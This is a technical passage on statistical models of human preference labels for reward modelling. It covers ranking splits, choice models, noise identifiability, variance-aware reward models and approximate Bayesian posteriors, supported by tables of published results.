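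The reward model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, predicted about 70 per cent of new pairwise choices correctly after training on pairs. After training on sets of four, it got fewer than half right and tended to give the short answers higher scores. When three informative answers share 70 per cent of the picks, each gets about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent that goes to the single short one. The three-to-one mix was deliberately lopsided, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen in a real reward model, but not how common it is.

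### Splitting rankings into pairs

Labels with more than two options are common, as in the InstructGPT rankings. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, participants score up to four replies to their opening message on a sliding scale, and the order of the scores gives a ranking. Xu and colleagues mention customer-service tools in which a human agent picks one of several suggested messages. Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to compare more than seven options.

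Researchers usually split rankings into pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting might fix the IIA problem, but warn that it may have other flaws. Whether splitting works depends on what the labeller provided. The table extends their example of two popular near-copies and one unpopular response to other label formats. It assumes that data are unlimited, that the near-copies share one reward, and that labellers order the near-copies at random when ranking them.

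| Labels | Model fitted | Predicted chance that a popular response beats the unpopular one (truth: 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two responses | Bradley-Terry | 60% |
| Best of three | Softmax | 43% |
| Best of three, split into winner–loser pairs | Bradley-Terry | 43% |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | 67% |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | Bradley-Terry | 60% |

Splitting a single best pick among three responses into pairs does not help, because an unpopular response gains two wins each time it comes first, while a popular one gains only one win over it when it comes first. Splitting a full ranking into pairs works because, in a random utility model, the order of two responses in the ranking depends only on each one's reward plus noise. Each pair therefore has the same probabilities as in a direct comparison.

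Plackett-Luce gets the order right but exaggerates the margin. When a labeller ranks both popular responses above the unpopular one, the model counts two separate wins, though both come from the same taste. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL*, identify the underlying assumption that two comparisons within one ranking are independent if they have no response in common. If a person ranks four copies of A and four copies of B, the model treats the result as four independent comparisons of A with B. They call such independence improbable for a single human evaluator, and suspect that the savings their theory derives from rankings are an artefact of the model.

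Zhu and colleagues argue for using Plackett-Luce directly. In the same linear setting as their result on pessimism, they compared an estimator that maximises the probability of the whole ranking with one that splits the ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If the labels follow a Plackett-Luce model, both estimators converge to the true rewards, but the full-ranking estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking estimator had a smaller error than the pairwise one as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

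That advantage depends on IIA being true. In the example above, more data would not bring the Plackett-Luce estimate any closer to 60 per cent, whereas splitting the rankings into pairs gives the right answer. Splitting therefore looks safer for estimating rewards when a set contains near-copies. It is less safe for estimating uncertainty, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the posterior too narrow.

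### Training on ranked choices

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested whether a language model learns more from multi-option labels when the training method uses them directly. They adapted DPO to accept either the single best response or the best k responses in order (a "top-k" label). In principle, their framework accepts any choice model with a tractable likelihood, and they list probit among the random utility models. They tested two choice models with simple formulas, the softmax (with its Plackett-Luce extension) and the rank-based Mallows-RMJ.

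In Mallows-RMJ, the probability of choosing a response depends only on its position in the true order. Each step down multiplies the probability by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5 and three responses, the probabilities are 57, 29 and 14 per cent, however large or small the differences in quality. This breaks IIA, but near-copies still take too much probability from other responses. If A beats B 67 per cent of the time, adding a copy of A that ranks just below it cuts B's chance from 33 to 14 per cent, while a softmax with the same starting odds would cut it to 20 per cent.

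For each of about 64,000 prompts, the language model being trained wrote five responses, and an existing reward model ranked them. The pairwise methods used only the best and worst of the five. The table gives results, as percentages, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two benchmarks in which another AI model judges its answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate corrected for answer length.

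| Method and labels | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-two ranking | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | – |
| Softmax, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Softmax, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
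| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

Training with a softmax on the best of five responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by eight points over DPO. The length-corrected rate hardly changed, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. Mallows-RMJ achieved a similar gain using the same pairs as DPO, so the gain did not require richer labels. On Arena-Hard, the lead over DPO largely disappeared when GPT-5-mini was the judge, and the remaining differences were smaller than the margins of error. Ranking responses beyond the top two brought no clear benefit.

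Results for the other two language models were also mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ with top-two labels had a higher plain AlpacaEval win rate than DPO (59.8 against 56.1 per cent) but a lower length-corrected win rate (55.6 against 58.0 per cent). On Mistral-7B, it scored clearly higher than DPO on both measures and tied with it on Arena-Hard.

Splitting rankings into all pairs gave the worst results of the three ways of using them, and took 11.5 hours of training compared with 3.5 for the ranked-choice methods. Splitting had the advantage in the earlier example, but the labels here were very different. A single reward model produced every ranking by sorting fixed scores, so there were no groups of labellers with different tastes, and removing a response never changed the order of the rest. The vote-splitting that Xu and colleagues described could not occur. The experiment shows how these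 training objectives perform on consistent machine-made rankings, but not how they would perform when people choose among responses that include near-copies.

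## What pairs, triples and ratings can reveal about the noise

A parameter is unidentifiable if two of its values predict the same probabilities in every comparison a labeller makes, because no amount of data can then separate them. The unit of the rewards is unidentifiable, but this is harmless because the modeller can fix it by convention. Unidentifiable noise parameters are a harder problem. A correlated probit has a covariance for every pair of responses, and some newer reward models learn a separate noise variance for each response. Pairwise labels, the usual kind, leave part of both models undetermined.

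### Why pairs cannot reveal correlations

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that for any correlated probit with at least three items, infinitely many other correlated probits give the same probability for every pair. This is easiest to see when all the rewards are equal. The difference between two noisy rewards then has mean zero, so each item wins half of its comparisons whatever the covariance matrix. This is why the correlation affects only the three-way choice in the earlier example of two near-copies.

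Unequal rewards do not solve the problem, as a count of the unknowns shows. With n items, pairs supply n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. The noise in the differences between items already has that many variances and covariances. There are also n − 1 reward margins to find, minus one unknown for the choice of unit. The unknowns therefore outnumber the probabilities by n − 2. With three items there are four unknowns and three probabilities, which leaves room for two quite different models to agree on every pair:

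| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A, B and C | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.7 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in B − A | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in C − A | 1 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in B − C | 1 | 0.6 |
| B beats A | 84% | 84% |
| C beats A | 69% | 69% |
| B beats C | 69% | 69% |
| A is the best of the three | 10% | 15% |

In Model 1 the noise on the three items is independent, while in Model 2 the noise on B and C tends to rise and fall together relative to A. The two models also assign C different rewards, so pairwise comparisons do not determine the reward margins once the noise can be correlated. The comparisons still determine the order, because the item with the higher reward always wins more than half the time. Knowing the order is enough for best-of-n sampling, but not for a KL penalty or an uncertainty penalty.

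### How triples fill the gap

Rankings of three items determine the whole model, up to the usual shift and unit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues obtain the chances of these rankings from simpler labels. The chance of the order A, B, C is the chance that B beats C minus the chance that B is the best of the three, so best-of-three picks and pairwise choices are together enough to determine the model. With exactly three items, the picks alone would not be enough, because they give only two independent percentages and the model has four unknowns.

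With three items, A, B and C, the ranking depends only on the differences between their noisy rewards, so we can plot each set of rewards as a point in a plane. Three lines through the origin mark the ties between A and B, B and C, and A and C, and cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. Across many choices, the points form an elliptical Gaussian cloud whose centre and shape are the unknowns.

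Stretching the plane until the cloud is circular with a standard deviation of 1 changes the angles between the lines but none of the probabilities. Each pairwise probability then gives the distance from the cloud's centre to one line. If 84 per cent of labellers prefer B to A, the centre is one unit from the line between A and B, on B's side. With these distances fixed, the probability inside a wedge between two lines always increases with the angle between them, so the ranking probabilities determine the new angles. Comparing these with the known original angles shows how the plane was stretched, and therefore the shape of the original cloud.

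With more than three items, each triple gives noise variances in its own unit. When two triples share a pair, that pair's noise variance must be the same in both, which puts all the triples on one scale.

Identifiability assumes unlimited data, and the finite-data result is less encouraging. To estimate every reward and covariance to within ε, the proposed algorithm needs a number of rankings that grows, ignoring logarithms, as

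n² / (ε² γ²⁴)

where γ is a lower limit on the probability of the rarest ranking of any three items. Halving the permitted error quadruples the requirement, but halving γ multiplies it by about 17 million. A matching lower bound confirms that n² and 1/ε² are unavoidable. It does not cover γ, so the 24th power may come from the method of proof. Some dependence on rare rankings makes sense, though, because they carry much of the information about strong correlations. For near-copies with a correlation of 0.9, each ranking that puts the third response between them has a probability of 5 per cent, compared with 17 per cent under independence. That change alone multiplies the bound by more than a trillion.

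Even the lower bound is a serious obstacle for language models, because it requires every pair of items to appear together in roughly 1/ε² comparisons. In reward modelling, an item is a response to a particular prompt, and most responses appear in only one comparison. A practical method would have to predict the covariance from the text instead of estimating each entry separately.

### What correlations added in experiments

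Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether correlations help to predict an individual's choices. For each test user, they took six items, gave the model the user's ranking of four, and had it predict which of the other two the user preferred. A correlated probit can use the ranking to make this prediction, much as a person's opinion of one film helps predict their opinion of its sequel. A logit model cannot, because its noise is independent across items. The table shows median accuracy.

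| Data | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal rewards, covariances of +1 and −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated, random rewards and covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi, ten-item-style set ranked in full by every user | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MovieLens films with over 10,000 ratings | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with over 100,000 ratings | 62% | 59% | 62% |

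In the first row, which is the case that pairs cannot resolve, only training on triples does better than guessing. On the real data, the gain over logit is two points for sushi and nothing for jokes or these two sets of films. The suggested reason is that some items are simply more popular than others, which a logit model already captures. Probit trained on pairs did worse than logit on all the real datasets. It also found correlations in simulations that had none, so parameters that the data cannot determine may make the model worse.

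The learned correlations were at least plausible: 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel, and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. They also changed which two kinds of sushi were chosen for a menu. The logit model chose two kinds of tuna, while the probit trained on triples chose one of those and sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. More test users found their favourite on the probit's menu.

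These experiments studied preferences for foods, jokes and films rather than language-model rewards, and nobody trained a policy on the results. Some of the film runs used a language model to turn film descriptions into numerical features, but people were still choosing between films.

### A separate variance for each response

Gaussian reward models omit the correlations that the probit family allows, but still give each response its own noise level. The network outputs a mean reward r and a standard deviation s for each response, and both go into the probit link given earlier. A large s is meant to indicate that people disagree about the response.

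*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) used such models to detect "hidden context", its term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they received. Independent Gaussian noise, as in Thurstone's model, is a special case in which the hidden context is a random error in judging each response.

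Their main theorem shows that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that ignores hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. This can differ from the ranking by average benefit. One of their examples is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 unit from an answer that omits the grant, and 20 per cent gain 10 units from one that includes it. Including it has the higher average benefit, 2 units against 0.8, but loses 80 per cent of comparisons. The choices would be the same if the poorer students gained only 1 unit, so pairwise choices between these answers cannot identify how much the minority gains.

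A learned variance can show that something is wrong, but it does not recover the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their models on Anthropic's preference data, where some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. An answer that complies with a dangerous request may win under one instruction and lose under the other. If it does only moderately well against poor answers and only moderately badly against good ones, a large variance fits this pattern better than any single reward. The models detected the conflict without input specifying which instruction applied. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

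### What pairwise labels leave open

The variance is harder to learn than this success might suggest. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise labels still do not determine the level or unit of the rewards, and that the learned standard deviations share that unit. Since labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, the level and unit could differ between prompts. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another would then not show that people disagree more about the first.

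Within a single prompt, these two freedoms are fairly harmless, at least for a penalty based on the standard deviation. A bigger problem is that a comparison depends on the two variances only through their sum, so a single pair cannot show which response is more controversial. For example, a reward margin of 1 gives a 76 per cent preference whether both standard deviations are 1 or one is 1.4 and the other 0.2. When two responses have equal means, their comparison contains no information about either variance. Comparing each response with several others could help, but typical datasets rarely include such comparisons, so the network has to rely on similarities between texts.

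### How two thresholds fix the mean and the variance

The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to add a rough quality label to individual responses, such as bad, normal or good. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, separate the three grades. In the Gaussian model, the chance that a response clears threshold k is

qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ)/s)

Write zₖ for Φ⁻¹(qₖ), the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold. Then r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r, which gives

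s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, the thresholds might be 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of people rate a response at least normal and 50 per cent rate it good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the figures for another response are 69 and 50 per cent, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. A direct comparison of the two would split evenly and would not reveal this difference in standard deviation. One threshold would not be enough, because many combinations of r and s give the same z₁. Thresholds very close together, or so extreme that nearly every response falls on the same side, are valid in theory but provide little information.

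In simulations where the true means and variances were known, the method recovered both from pairwise and threshold labels together, but not from pairwise labels alone. It still outperformed a plain Gaussian model when 40 per cent of the threshold labels were corrupted.

A related method, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), grades responses without assuming a Gaussian distribution. A language model gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9, so the distribution can have two peaks if opinion is split. Quality labels tie bad responses to scores of 1 to 3, normal ones to 4 to 6 and good ones to 7 to 9. For a 32-billion-parameter model, these labels made stated confidence more accurate but barely changed how well the model ranked responses. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points,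 while the average score on four reward-model benchmarks went from 74.2 to 73.9.

### Results on real preference data

Fang and colleagues tested their method on four datasets with several votes per comparison. The voters were people in three of the datasets and ten existing reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. None of the datasets had suitable quality labels, so the researchers generated them with either Skywork, a strong reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for networks with 1 billion parameters.

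| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with Skywork labels | Gaussian with DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels | Gaussian with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

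Learning a variance from pairs alone improved results on one dataset and worsened them on three. Adding quality labels usually gave the best result, but the gain over Bradley-Terry was large only on MultiPref. Even there, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes instead of vote shares reached 58.6 per cent. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the differences were smaller and sometimes reversed. Among 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3 per cent and the Gaussian model with Skywork labels scored 56.3 per cent.

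The team then used 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref as proxies. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the gold reward on 500 prompts. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses, the models with quality labels selected better responses than the others, and the Skywork version did best. Choosing by a low quantile of each response's distribution, which amounts to penalising the learned standard deviation, improved the gold reward further.

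The team also trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold reward stayed high with the quality-label models but soon fell with both the plain Gaussian model and Bradley-Terry trained on majority votes. A variance output was evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

The quality labels identified the variance, but they also added information about which responses are good, and either could have contributed to the improvement. Skywork scores 93 per cent on RewardBench, far above any model in the table, so part of the improvement may come from imitating a better reward model. The comparison did not include a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels, which would have separated the two explanations.

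The derivation also assumes that the quality labels and the preferences reflect the same spread of opinion. Here a single automated judge scored each response, so the labels do not directly record how much people disagree. The quality labels did weaken the correlation between the learned means and standard deviations, but that does not show that the standard deviations match human disagreement.

### Disagreement is different from lack of evidence

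Even a perfectly estimated s would measure label noise, whereas the width of a posterior measures epistemic uncertainty. More ratings of the response above, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, would narrow the posterior over the mean, but opinions would still have a standard deviation of 2.

One of the two quantities can also be large when the other is small. A response on a divisive topic has a large s and a narrow posterior if it has been labelled many times. The rhyming summary that no labeller has seen might have a small true s, because readers would agree about it, but its posterior should be wide. A Gaussian reward model still predicts s for that summary, using the same network that produces the mean, and with no relevant labels the prediction is no more trustworthy than the mean. A penalty on s discourages divisive responses, which may be desirable, but nothing in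 the training makes s grow where labels are scarce.

Descriptions of these models often don't distinguish the model's confidence from disagreement among annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents the spread of its scores as a measure of both, and its training objective has no term that separates them.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, separate labeller noise from uncertainty about the rewards. Their model uses a logit link and multiplies the reward margin by a scale that depends on information about the labeller, such as age or expertise. A labeller with a large scale nearly always picks the better response, one with a scale near zero picks almost at random, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the worse response. Identifiability is a problem here too,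 since doubling every scale and halving every reward changes no prediction, so they fix one part of the scale function in advance. The width of their confidence intervals for the rewards shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, whereas a careless labeller's scale stays near zero however many labels there are.

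## Posteriors from a Gaussian prior, exact and approximate

The posterior is easiest to study when the reward is linear in fixed features. Suppose z is a list of numbers describing a prompt and response, such as the answer's length and how many of its claims are correct, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = θᵀz. The weights θ are unknown and have a Gaussian prior, so every reward and reward margin is Gaussian before any labels are observed. A label shows only which of two noisy rewards was larger, not by how much, so the posterior isn't Gaussian under a probit or logit link.

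A Gaussian prior has justifications besides convenience. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of what a prior for Bradley-Terry scores should satisfy, for example that exchanging winning and losing should make no difference. Independent Gaussians are one of two families found to meet all four of the analysis's requirements.

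### One label worked by hand

Take a single pair whose margin d has the prior N(0, 1), and a probit link Φ(d). A labeller picks A. The prior times the likelihood is φ(d)Φ(d). Before the label arrived, A and B were equally likely to win, so this product integrates to one half, and the posterior density is

p(d | A wins) = 2φ(d)Φ(d)

This posterior density is the derivative of Φ(d)², the distribution function of the larger of two independent standard normal draws. Its mean is therefore 1/√π, or 0.564, and its variance is 1 − 1/π, or 0.682. B is the better response, meaning the margin is negative, with probability Φ(0)², or 25 per cent. A will win the next comparison with probability 2/3, the chance that a third such draw falls below the larger of the first two.

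The density peaks at d = 0.506, where d = φ(d)/Φ(d). The peak lies below the mean because the right tail is slightly longer than the left. A Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian at this peak and sets its variance to the inverse of the log posterior's curvature there. The prior contributes 1 to the curvature and the label contributes 0.512, so the variance is 1/1.512, or 0.661. In this small problem, the Laplace approximation underestimates the mean by 10 per cent and the variance by 3 per cent.

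To compute the logit posterior on the same scale, we replace Φ(d) with σ(1.702d) and integrate numerically. The mean is 0.565, the variance 0.681 and the mode 0.506, so one label leaves almost the same posterior under either link. But the Laplace variance for logit is 0.623, because the matched logistic curve bends more sharply near zero than the normal one. In this example, the approximation affects the posterior width much more than the link does.

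### The exact probit posterior

Durante (2018), in *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals*, proved that the same kind of formula holds for any number of labels and features. Let S be the prior covariance of θ, with prior mean zero. For each label i, let wᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix W. The posterior density is then

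p(θ | labels) = φ(θ; S) · Φ(θᵀw₁) ⋯ Φ(θᵀwₙ) / Φₙ(0; I + WSWᵀ)

The first factor is the Gaussian prior. Each Φ(θᵀwᵢ) is the probability of one observed choice, so it reduces the density at values of θ that make that choice unlikely. The denominator is the probability, under the prior, that all n comparisons turn out as they did, and it makes the expression integrate to one.

The denominator is the probability, under the prior, that the noisy margins in all n comparisons are positive. The noisy margin in comparison i, gᵢ, is θᵀwᵢ plus standard normal noise, and the labeller picks the winner over the loser when gᵢ is positive. Under the prior, the n margins are jointly Gaussian with covariance I + WSWᵀ, where I comes from the labellers' noise and WSWᵀ from uncertainty about the weights. The margins are correlated because comparisons that involve similar features depend on the same weights.

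This distribution is a unified skew-normal, a Gaussian skewed by the distribution function of another Gaussian. In Durante's result, two of its five parameters, the location and scale, are the same as the prior's, and the data enter only through the other three, which govern the skewing. The posterior mean and covariance depend on all five parameters, so they are not the same as the location and scale.

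The posterior for any one weight, or for the reward of any response, is again unified skew-normal. A unified skew-normal prior also gives a unified skew-normal posterior, so the current posterior can serve as the prior for new comparisons. The probability that A beats B in a new comparison is the integral in the denominator with that result included, divided by the same integral without it. In the example above, the chance of two wins in a row is 1/3 and the chance of one win is 1/2, and their ratio is the 2/3 found earlier.

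Fasano and Durante (2020), in *A Class of Conjugate Priors for Multinomial Probit Models*, extended the result to choices among several options. Each choice of the best of K responses gives K − 1 positive noisy margins, one for each rejected response. The noise may be correlated across options if its covariance is known. A full ranking of K responses also gives K − 1 inequalities, one for each pair of adjacent responses, so the same argument applies.

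### Why a closed form is still expensive

The denominator is an integral in n dimensions, or n(K − 1) for best-of-K picks. For one label it is 1/2, and for two it has the arcsine formula from the example of near-copies, but for four or more there is generally no elementary formula. Simple simulation doesn't help much, because the denominator can be tiny. For 100 unrelated comparisons it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a program that drew noisy margins from the prior and counted how often all 100 were positive would in practice never record a success.

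Better methods concentrate the simulation where the margins are positive and correct for having done so. According to *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions* (Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues, 2022), these methods work well up to a few hundred dimensions and then slow down. Newer ones exploit structure in the covariance matrix, and have computed individual predictions with tens of thousands of observations. The number of observations limits these methods much more than the number of features does. This is a problem for reward modelling, where the 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used would need an integral in 100,000 dimensions, and even a thousand best-of-four picks would need one in 3,000.

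### Sampling instead of integrating

Random draws from the posterior can replace these integrals, since their average and spread estimate the posterior mean and variance. The noisy margins make this simple for probit. If we could see the numbers gᵢ, finding θ would be ordinary linear regression, with the Gaussian posterior

θ | g ~ N(VWᵀg, V), where V = (S⁻¹ + WᵀW)⁻¹

Albert and Chib used this in a 1993 sampler that alternates between two steps. Given the current θ, it draws each noisy margin gᵢ from a normal distribution with mean θᵀwᵢ and variance 1, cut off below zero. Given those margins, it draws a new θ from the formula above. In the one-label example, if d is currently 0, the noisy margin averages 0.80. If the draw is 0.80, the new d is drawn from N(0.40, 0.5).

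In the long run the draws follow the exact posterior, including its skewness, but successive draws can be very similar because each new margin stays within about one unit of noise of the previous one. If the posterior standard deviation is 19, as in an example below, the sampler takes a couple of hundred steps to move that far.

Durante's formula leads to a sampler without this problem. It draws all the noisy margins from their joint distribution, cut off at zero, and then draws θ once, so each draw is independent of the last. He compared it with three established samplers, taking 20,000 draws from each method, on gene-expression data with 50 tissue samples, labelled cancerous or normal, and 517 coefficients. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision, and it varies by coefficient.

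| Sampler | Draws per second | Effective sample size, worst coefficient | Effective sample size, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified skew-normal | 887 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Albert–Chib | 13 | 55 | 3,687 |
| Hamiltonian (no-U-turn) | 16 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Adaptive Metropolis–Hastings | 19 | 29 | 59 |

The Albert–Chib sampler took about half a minute to produce the equivalent of one independent draw for its worst-mixing coefficient. Because it mixed slowly, its posterior means and predicted probabilities scattered around the exact values, whereas those of the skew-normal and Hamiltonian samplers matched them almost perfectly. The skew-normal sampler's advantage depends on having few labels, because drawing the truncated margins jointly gets harder as the number of labels grows.

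The logit link has no Gaussian noisy margins, but a different auxiliary variable does the same job. For a comparison whose winner leads by m,

σ(m) = ½ · exp(m/2) · E[exp(−ωm²/2)]

where the average is over a positive random number ω from a distribution called Pólya-Gamma. For a fixed ω the exponent is quadratic in m, so the label behaves like a Gaussian measurement of the margin with precision ω. The sampler alternates between drawing an ω for every label and drawing θ from the resulting Gaussian. The average ω is 0.25 when the current margin is zero and 0.083 when it is 6 in either direction, so it gives lopsided comparisons less weight.

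Jayasinghe and colleagues use this sampler to rank items such as student essays. Rerunning it for every candidate pair would be too slow a way to choose which pair a judge should see next, so they approximate each possible update with a Gaussian that has the right mean and variance. In simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30 per cent of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking. Fasano, Durante and Zanella (2019), in *Scalable and accurate variational Bayes for high-dimensional binary regression models*, warn that both auxiliary-variable samplers mix poorly when there are many features, especially if one outcome is much more common than the other.

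### Faster approximations and their errors

Faster methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, and they differ in how they choose it.

The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred at the posterior's peak, and computing it takes little more work than fitting the reward model. It is symmetric and depends only on the posterior's shape at that peak.

**Expectation propagation** gives each label its own Gaussian-shaped factor in place of the true Φ(θᵀwᵢ). It replaces one label's factor with the true one and calculates the mean and covariance of the result. This is easy because a unified skew-normal with one label needs only a one-dimensional integral. It then adjusts that label's factor so that the overall Gaussian has this mean and covariance, moves on to the next label, and repeats until the factors stop changing. The final approximation has no skewness, and the process is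 not guaranteed to converge in general.

**Mean-field variational Bayes.** Variational methods approximate the posterior with the closest member of a simple family, as measured by KL divergence. The mean-field family assumes that the weights and the noisy margins are independent. For probit, this gives the weights a Gaussian distribution with covariance V, the covariance given above for when the noisy margins are known exactly. Mean-field therefore understates the variance, because it treats each choice as if the labeller had reported the noisy margin itself. V also depends on which pairs people compared but not on which options they chose. Fasano and colleagues show that the mean is the posterior mode, so it is no better than Laplace's.

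In **partially factorised variational Bayes**, Fasano and colleagues drop the assumption that the weights are independent of the noisy margins. They keep the exact regression formula for θ given g, and assume only that the noisy margins are independent of one another. The result is an easily computed unified skew-normal, which retains skewness and takes about as much computation as mean-field. The approximation is worst when many labels concern the same few features, because their noisy margins are then strongly correlated.

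The table compares these methods on three small problems with exact answers. The first is the one-label example and the second adds another win for A. In the third, the two responses differ by one unit on each of 1,000 features, each weight has prior variance 1, and A wins once. Each entry is the posterior mean of the margin, with its variance in brackets.

| Method | One win | Two wins | One win, 1,000 features |
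|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probit posterior | 0.56 (0.68) | 0.85 (0.56) | 25.2 (364) |
| Laplace | 0.51 (0.66) | 0.77 (0.53) | 3.1 (93) |
| Expectation propagation | 0.56 (0.68) | 0.85 (0.55) | 25.2 (364) |
| Mean-field | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.77 (0.33) | 3.1 (1.0) |
| Partially factorised | 0.56 (0.68) | 0.83 (0.50) | 25.2 (364) |

In the third problem the prior margin has a standard deviation of 32, and any margin above about 3 explains the win almost perfectly. The exact posterior is therefore close to the positive half of the prior. Its peak is at the smallest margin that explains the win well, far from most of the probability, and the Laplace and mean-field approximations are both centred there. Laplace gives a 37 per cent chance that the margin is negative, compared with 1 per cent under the exact posterior. Mean-field gives a standard deviation of 1, compared with 19 under the exact posterior.

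Expectation propagation gives the right mean and variance, but its symmetric approximation puts 9 per cent of the probability on negative margins. That error would not affect a penalty based on the variance, but a penalty based on a low quantile of the reward would penalise this response too heavily.

Fasano and colleagues proved that the problem with the mode is general when features greatly outnumber labels. As the number of suitably random features grows and each weight's prior variance stays fixed, the length of the exact posterior mean approaches 0.80√n prior standard deviations of one weight, where n is the number of labels. This is about 8 for 100 labels. The length of the mode approaches zero. They conclude that people should avoid both the mode as an estimate and the Laplace approximation in such settings. The error of the partially factorised method vanishes in the same limit, and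 the method took a few seconds on an Alzheimer's dataset with 9,036 predictors.

How much this matters depends on the prior. Making each weight's prior variance inversely proportional to the number of features keeps the variance of the margin fixed, and for a single label this reduces the errors to those in the first column. With a fixed number of features and comparisons that cover them all, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as labels are added, so the Laplace approximation improves. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove a similar result for Bradley-Terry scores even when an algorithm chooses the pairs, provided that it sometimes chooses at random.

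Published tests generally favour expectation propagation among the Gaussian approximations. Anceschi and colleagues report that it was remarkably accurate in simulations with 200 observations and between 10 and 1,200 features. The data came from a related model in which some outcomes are exact numbers and others are known only to fall below a threshold. Anceschi and colleagues also cite theory showing that its error shrinks faster than Laplace's as data accumulate. For large problems, it still takes more computation than the variational methods, even after they made it more efficient.

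Evidence from problems as large as reward modelling is scarcer. *Leave Pima Indians alone* (2015), a review of computation for probit and logit models, criticises most papers for testing a new algorithm on a few small datasets and comparing it only with Gibbs sampling, the family that includes Albert and Chib's method. The diabetes dataset named in the review's title has eight predictors.

With the probit link, any of the Gaussian approximations gives a simple formula for the probability of a choice. If the margin has posterior mean m and variance v, the probability that A wins is Φ(m/√(1 + v)). When m is 1, this is 84 per cent if v is zero and 69 per cent if v is 3, so uncertainty pulls the prediction towards one half. The logit link has no such formula. Simpson and Gurevych (2019) say in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* that they chose probit for this reason.

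*Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (2025) extends the partially factorised method to ordered categories, such as the bad, normal and good ratings that Fang and colleagues added to pairwise data.

### How the link affects posterior width

In a Laplace approximation, the link affects the covariance through a single number for each label:

Covariance of θ = (S⁻¹ + c₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + cₙwₙwₙᵀ)⁻¹

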